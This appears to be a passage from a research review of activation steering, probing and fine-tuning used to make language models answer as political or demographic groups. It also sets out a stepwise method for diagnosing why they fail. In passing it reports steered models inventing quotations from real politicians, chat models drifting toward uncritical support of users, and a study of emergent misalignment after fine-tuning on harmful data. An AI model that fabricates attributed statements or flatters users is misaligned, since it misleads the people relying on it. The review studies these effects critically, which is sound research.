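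The liberal result in Turkish rests on fewer than half of the 62 propositions. If the model stopped answering on some topics more than others, its position could move even if its remaining answers stayed the same. Gurgurov and colleagues could check this by scoring the steered and unsteered models only on propositions both answered.

### Steering between demographic groups

A liberal-to-conservative direction does little to help a researcher who wants the model to answer as a Catholic or a low-income person. Jahanparast and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders trained on the output of attention heads to look for features specific to each group. They found features that respond selectively to different groups, and could change them to move the model's answers closer to a group or further from it.

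The details again come from the machine-written online summary of the paper. To steer from the South to the Northeast, the researchers kept a prompt that named the South, set its features to zero, and inserted the Northeast's features at 5 to 25 times their usual strength. They chose the strength on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. According to the summary, their measure of success was

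*R* = 1 − KL(p_target, p_steered) / KL(p_target, p_start),

where p_start and p_target are the model's *own* answers when the prompt names the first group and the second. A score of 1 means that steering had the same effect as changing the group's name in the prompt, and 0 means that it brought the answers no closer.

| Direction | *R* |
|---|---|
| Less than high school to college or more | 0.94 |
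| Income under $30,000 to $100,000 or more | 0.89 |
| Protestant to atheist | 0.63 |
| Atheist to Protestant | 0.37 |
| Average of 17 directions | 0.44 |

Education and income were the easiest to steer, while steering religion worked better in one direction than the other. The researchers left ideology out because its features weren't selective enough. This doesn't show that the models lacked information about ideology, since Kim and colleagues steered one of these models, Vicuna-7B, from left to right by changing many heads at once. The information may be spread over features that also respond to other things.

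Steered answers can have a high *R* and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model puts support for a policy at 50% among Southerners and 52% among Northeasterners, when the real figure for the Northeast is 80%. Steering that moves the answer from 50% to 52% scores a perfect 1, even though the answer is still 28 points too low. The experiment therefore shows that these features carry the information the model uses to distinguish groups, but not that steering brings out knowledge that a prompt leaves unused.

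The education result also differs from Robbani's finding that patches for education with income had no clear effect in Mistral-7B. Robbani mostly patched one layer at a time at normal strength, while Jahanparast and colleagues changed ten layers (9 to 18) and amplified the features.

### A more conservative answer or a more accurate one

Most of the political experiments measure whether steered text sounds more liberal or more conservative. On that scale, a caricature scores higher than an accurate answer. The invented figures below show why. Before steering, the model takes the conservative side 20% of the time on each of three issues. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of taking that side on all three.

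| Issue | Real conservatives on the conservative side | Unsteered model | Log-odds + 2 | Log-odds + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun laws | 85% | 20% | 65% | 93% |
| Taxes | 65% | 20% | 65% | 93% |
| Pensions | 45% | 20% | 65% | 93% |
| Average error | – | 45 points | 13 points | 28 points |

The strongest steering produces the most conservative answers, but its error is more than double that of the moderate setting. Even the moderate setting gets only the average right, because it makes conservatives equally united on all three issues when most of them take the other side on pensions. Meister and colleagues point out that persona prompts also risk stereotyping and exaggerating polarisation. With steering, a researcher can also increase the strength, α, for as long as the text stays readable.

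A real model won't respond equally to steering on every issue. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. They suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on the first two. This unevenness might make the model's answers more or less like those of real conservatives. Only a comparison with survey answers could show which, and none of the four political studies made one. A fair comparison would also need separate questions for choosing α and for scoring.

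A single direction may also be too simple to represent these groups. Someone who wants low taxes and legal abortion has no obvious place on a line from liberal to conservative. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that using a single axis can mix up different political concepts, and they propose four dimensions instead.

Tam's results suggest that the partisan information in Llama-3.1 doesn't all lie along one line either. Besides adding the direction, Tam tried removing it by subtracting the part of the activations *x* that points along *v*. Some completions still leaned left and others right. The model described repealing Obamacare as a public health crisis and Medicare for All as a step back for patient care.

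Adding the direction produced the expected view in only three of the five political examples that Tam chose to print. On repealing Obamacare, both the leftward and the rightward completion opposed repeal. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, the *leftward* completion quoted Barack Obama calling it a "grave threat", while the rightward one argued that a law setting the number at 13 would be constitutional. Tam tested 150 prompts and describes the changes as systematic and predictable, but doesn't say how many completions matched the intended side.

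### Damaged text, added content and unrelated changes

Strong steering makes text incoherent. When α went beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the responses from each of Kim and colleagues' three models were coherent. At −50, Mistral repeated the same phrase endlessly. Zhang had to limit the voting test to ±20 because ±30 often produced nonsense. The damage can also differ by direction. Asked to rewrite a statement on transgender rights neutrally, Llama-2 produced fluent progressive rhetoric when Zhang steered it to the left but drifted into incoherence when steered to the right. The same α may push the model further from its normal activations on one side than on the other, so this difference doesn't show that the model knows progressive arguments better.

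In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspect that steering the residual stream reduces coherence because it also amplifies unrelated features. They propose changing just three attention heads that control persona and style. Kim and colleagues also changed only attention heads, up to 96 of them, so restricting the change to attention heads isn't enough by itself.

Moderate steering can add unrequested content while leaving the text fluent. Tam's gentlest setting, which changed the activations by 15% of their size, produced a quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman, with an invented estimate of a tax increase. Leftward steering likewise produced statements attributed to prominent Democrats. The model matched speakers to sides fairly well, so it evidently had information about their political affiliations, but Tam couldn't trace the statements to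 anything these people had said. A researcher who treated such text as a report of what conservatives believe would be relying on fabricated evidence.

The direction may not have caused the fabrications. Removing it also led the model to invent a newspaper byline, and Tam's printed examples don't include the unsteered completions. Llama may invent sources whenever it continues a sentence that reads like the start of a news article.

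Political steering can change answers to questions that aren't about politics. When someone asked where in the US to move, Tam's leftward steering produced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and rightward steering produced Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. The city lists may reflect where liberals and conservatives prefer to live, or they may reflect a stereotype, and again only data on real people could settle it. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, stronger steering changed the subject. The unsteered text used both "he" and "she", and as the strength rose, the model turned to discussing gender in nursing and then in education. A scorer who counts mentions of a theme would record this as success.

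### Which controls are missing

All four political studies steered in both directions. If steering only damaged the model, the text would probably change in the same way whether α was positive or negative. The steady trend in Kim and colleagues' ratings therefore suggests that the direction itself matters. Kim and colleagues, Zhang, and Gurgurov and colleagues also compared steered text with unsteered text, which shows how far the model moved from its default.

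But none of the four studies' main results include a comparison with a random direction of the same size. Kim and colleagues' shuffled scores tested only the probes. Random directions barely changed the film recommendations in Yan and colleagues' experiment, so they may well do little here, but the sign changes in Zhang's results make the check worthwhile. A tester could steer along perhaps 100 random directions and count how many shift the text as much as the ideology direction does. Steering along an unrelated contrast, such as formal against informal writing, would be a harder test, because that direction also represents a real feature of text.

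The four studies also steered only chat models, so they can't show what post-training changed. Repeating the experiment on the matching base models would help. If post-training shifted the default by a fixed amount in the log-odds, as one-sided training might, the chat model would need stronger steering than its base model to reach the same conservative answer. With that steering, it should distinguish between issues and groups as well as the base model does. If both models needed equally strong steering, the difficulty would more likely date from pretraining. Researchers would have to fit a direction to each model separately and measure its effect on the log-odds, because the same α may not have the same effect in both.

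## Combining the tests in one diagnosis

None of these methods alone can identify the cause of poor steerability. A recognition test, for example, can show that a chat model knows what farmers think, but not why it fails to answer as a farmer. An investigator needs several tests and should start with those that take the least effort, because they can reveal a fault in the measurement that would undermine every later result.

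### The order of the tests

| Step | What the investigator does | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurement checks | Reverses the answer options, compares answer formats, counts refusals | Yes |
| 2. Prompt changes | Describes the group differently, adds examples, asks for percentages | Yes |
| 3. Recognition test | Asks which answer fits the group | Yes |
| 4. Base comparison | Asks the base model the same questions | Only if the developer offers the base model |
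| 5. Small fine-tune | Trains the chat model on a few examples about other groups and topics | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning |
| 6. Probe | Predicts the group's answers from the activations | No |
| 7. Intervention | Changes the activations and checks the answers | No |

Investigators can study closed models through more than their written answers. Liu and colleagues obtained letter probabilities through the commercial interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Both methods can provide good evidence for or against missing knowledge. But developers of closed models seldom release the base model, and without it an investigator can hardly tell whether post-training caused the failure.

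### Which results favour which cause

| Results | Cause favoured | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends heavily on option order or answer format | Faulty measurement | A real failure may remain once the test is fixed |
| The base model is steerable, and the chat model passes recognition but doesn't answer as the group | Trained disposition | Post-training may have caused a read-out failure |
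| The base model is steerable, but the chat model fails recognition, a small fine-tune doesn't help, and a new probe finds less than in the base model | Missing capability, because post-training erased it | The fine-tune may have been too weak |
| The base model fails even with examples, and a probe does no better than the group-blind baseline | Missing knowledge | The probe may have read the wrong layer |
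| A probe beats the group-blind baseline, but naming the group hardly moves the answers of either model | Read-out failure from pretraining | The probe may have learnt the answers from its training data |

Real models don't always fit one row. In Robbani's study, naming a different group hardly changed the answers of either version of Mistral-7B, which fits a read-out failure. But the probes did worse than the group-blind baseline, which fits missing knowledge. Robbani suggests that both problems are present. The model has a good internal map for some types of group but barely uses it in its answers, and it lacks a good map for others.

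### An invented case

The figures in this example are invented. An open chat model gives almost the same answers for American farmers as for the general public on 40 two-option questions about water rules. On each question, the "farmers' answer" is the one more popular among farmers than among the public. On average, 70% of farmers and 40% of the public choose it, so a fully steerable model would show a 30-point gap between the two groups.

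| Step | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurement | The model gives the farmers' answer 44% of the time as a farmer and 42% as a member of the public, a separation of 2/30, or 0.07. Reversing the options changes 2 of its 40 choices. | The failure is real |
| 2. Prompts | When the model states percentages, they are 48% and 42%, a separation of 0.20. Adding farmers' answers about schools raises it to 0.23. | Weak evidence for missing knowledge |
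| 3. Recognition | The model picks the farmers' answer on 30 questions. Guessing would get about 20. | It knows something about farmers |
| 4. Base model | With an interview-style prompt, the base model gives 61% and 40%, a separation of 0.70. The chat model stays at 0.20. | Post-training is responsible |
| 5. Fine-tune | After 100 examples about other groups and topics, separation is 0.60. After 100 examples that name no group, it is 0.23. | The ability survived post-training |
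| 6. Probe | A probe on one middle layer misses the farmers' real percentages by 31 points on average. The group-blind baseline misses by 30. | Missing knowledge |

After step 5, trained disposition is the leading explanation, and the investigator might be 90% confident that the chat model knows what farmers think. The probe's failure is evidence against this. If such a probe fails 40% of the time when the knowledge is present and 90% of the time when it is absent, the odds that the knowledge is present fall from 9:1 to 4:1, and the investigator's confidence falls to 80%.

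To settle the conflict, the investigator looks for a flaw in each test. The model can't have passed the recognition test just by assuming that farmers oppose every rule, because the farmers favour a rule on 14 of the 40 questions and the model got 10 of those right.

The probe has a more serious flaw. Like Robbani's probes, it read too few layers and was trained only to reduce total error. The investigator fits new probes at every layer to predict how far each group differs from the average answer, and chooses the layer using groups other than farmers. The chosen probe predicts 18 of the 30 points separating farmers from the public, while a control probe trained on shuffled answers predicts 1. The new result should replace the first one, since the first probe tested the same thing poorly. Confidence that the model has the knowledge returns to at least 90%. A new probe on the base model predicts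 19 points, so post-training seems to have left the information almost intact.

In step 7, steering several layers towards farmers raises the chat model's share of farmers' answers from 44% to 62%, while random directions of the same size change it by at most 3 points. The best explanation is again a trained disposition, although a read-out failure caused by post-training could produce the same results. As with refusals, uncontroversial questions would help separate the two. If the model distinguishes farmers from the public on questions about breakfast but not on questions about water rules, a trained disposition becomes more likely.

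This conclusion depends most on the base comparison. If the base model's separation had also been 0.07, with every other result unchanged, the evidence would favour a read-out failure from pretraining.

### Why the evidence can't simply be multiplied

Each test result has a likelihood ratio, but multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the model has the knowledge. In general, for two results *A* and *B* and a hypothesis *H*,

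P(*A* and *B* | *H*) = P(*A* | *H*) · P(*B* | *A*, *H*).

Passing the recognition test and improving after the small fine-tune may be overlapping evidence that a model knows what farmers think, because a model that passed recognition by using a stereotype could use the same stereotype after the fine-tune. Suppose each result, taken alone, is four times as likely if the model has the knowledge. Multiplying the two ratios as if the results were independent gives 16, which would raise a 50% probability that the model has the knowledge to 94%. But among models that passed recognition, perhaps 90% of those with the knowledge and 75% of those without it would also improve after the fine-tune. The fine-tune then contributes a factor of 1.2, so the combined ratio is 4.8 and the probability is 83%.

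Survey data create the same problem. If a panel's few hundred farmers are unrepresentative, a fine-tune and a probe trained on that panel will reproduce its errors and still look accurate when the investigator scores them on it. All the real answers in Robbani's study come from Pew, which Robbani lists as a limitation. It is better to use separate questions for the fine-tune, the probe and the scoring, and to do the final scoring on another institution's survey, as Suh and colleagues did with the General Social Survey.

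A fine-tune can also distort the results of a later probe. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained probes that almost perfectly distinguished models fine-tuned on wrong answers from honest ones. But probes did equally well at distinguishing two fine-tunes unrelated to honesty. An investigator should therefore fit the probe to the original chat model, not the fine-tuned copy from step 5.

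To estimate how strongly the tests depend on one another, researchers would have to run all of them on many models known to have or lack the knowledge. Until then, it is safer to treat tests that share data or wording as only somewhat stronger evidence than a single test.

### A good probe and a failed intervention

If a probe succeeds but steering does nothing, the intervention may have used the wrong direction or layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models. The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering directions were closer to the difference between averages.

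The effect of steering also depends on which layers are steered. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering at the layer where a probe was most accurate had almost no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could detect one concept from layer 1, but the concept didn't line up with the model's output until layer 19 of 26. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a single layer faded within a few layers, while steering a range of layers changed the final output.

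An investigator can check whether an intervention had a reasonable chance of working before counting its failure as evidence. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that simple measures of how well two sets of activations separate correlated strongly with how well steering worked. If the activations for farmers and the public barely separate, a failed intervention adds little evidence.

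### Published audits that combine methods

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest published audits, though it covers advice rather than group opinions. It used AI judges to sort replies to people's problems into five approaches, including constructive support, constructive challenge and neutral practical help, with highly rated human replies as the reference. In Olmo-3-7B, the share of supportive replies rose from 27% in the base model to 74% in the final chat model. The model could challenge people constructively but rarely did. Adding guidance drawn from the human reply to the prompt made it about three times as likely to produce a constructive challenge in at least one of six attempts, but this raised the figure to only 22–23%.

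A probe on the chat model's activations then identified the right approach with 65% accuracy, while the model's replies took it only 31% of the time. This gap is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. A probe that read only the model's word representations, before any layer had processed them, scored 60%. The probes also chose among three approaches, so guessing would score about 33%, whereas the replies could fall into two other categories that always counted as wrong.

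Fine-tuning the model to imitate human replies raised the probe's accuracy to 68% but lowered the replies' accuracy to 23%. Kumar and colleagues resolved this conflict by examining the errors. The tuned model had become better at choosing between support and challenge, but its challenges were often merely cynical and its support often encouraged people's mistakes. When AI judges and human raters disagreed about whether the best-trained model was more harmful, the researchers reported both results and warned against treating the judges' scores as evidence of safety.

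*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) combined prompts with patching and steering to test whether models give locally appropriate answers about names, cities and customs. Gemma-2-9B scored 35 points higher when an English prompt named the user's country than when the question was in the local language but named no country. The model therefore had the knowledge and could be steered to use it, but didn't use it by default. Naming the country also made the model's stories more alike and more stereotyped. Steering produced local answers without these drawbacks, so they came from the prompt rather than from a limit in what the model knew. GPT-4o could be tested only with prompts, and it refused 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt named no country, so its score mixes refusal with knowledge.

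*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports evidence from behaviour and activations that suggests a real loss of ability. Models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers when playing a character. In the Qwen3-235B model fine-tuned on this data, activations for different characters also varied along fewer dimensions than in the original model or one fine-tuned on harmless data. If a small fine-tune failed to restore the characters, that would strengthen the case that training had erased some ability.

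### Different verdicts for the same model

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with their chat versions on 59 Pew questions about economics, and finds opposite results on two tasks. The models answered in free text as individual respondents in one task, and estimated the percentage of a group that would choose each answer in the other. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the general public and six groups.

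| Model | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, chat | Percentages, base | Percentages, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Two of the three chat models estimated percentages better than their base models did. In the individual answers, however, differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the chat models. An investigator who looked only at those answers would conclude that post-training had damaged the models' grasp of public opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues treat the tasks as measuring different abilities.

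For a third task, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) asked models to predict a person's yes-or-no answer from that person's other answers to the same questionnaire. Here, instruction tuning improved the models' predictions.

The cause can also depend on the group and topic, as Ball and colleagues' uneven results across voter attributes suggest. Training might make a model avoid saying what Catholics think about abortion, while its training data might contain almost nothing about what Mongolians think about pensions. These failures need different remedies, and an average score would hide the difference, so an investigator should diagnose each combination of group, topic and task separately.
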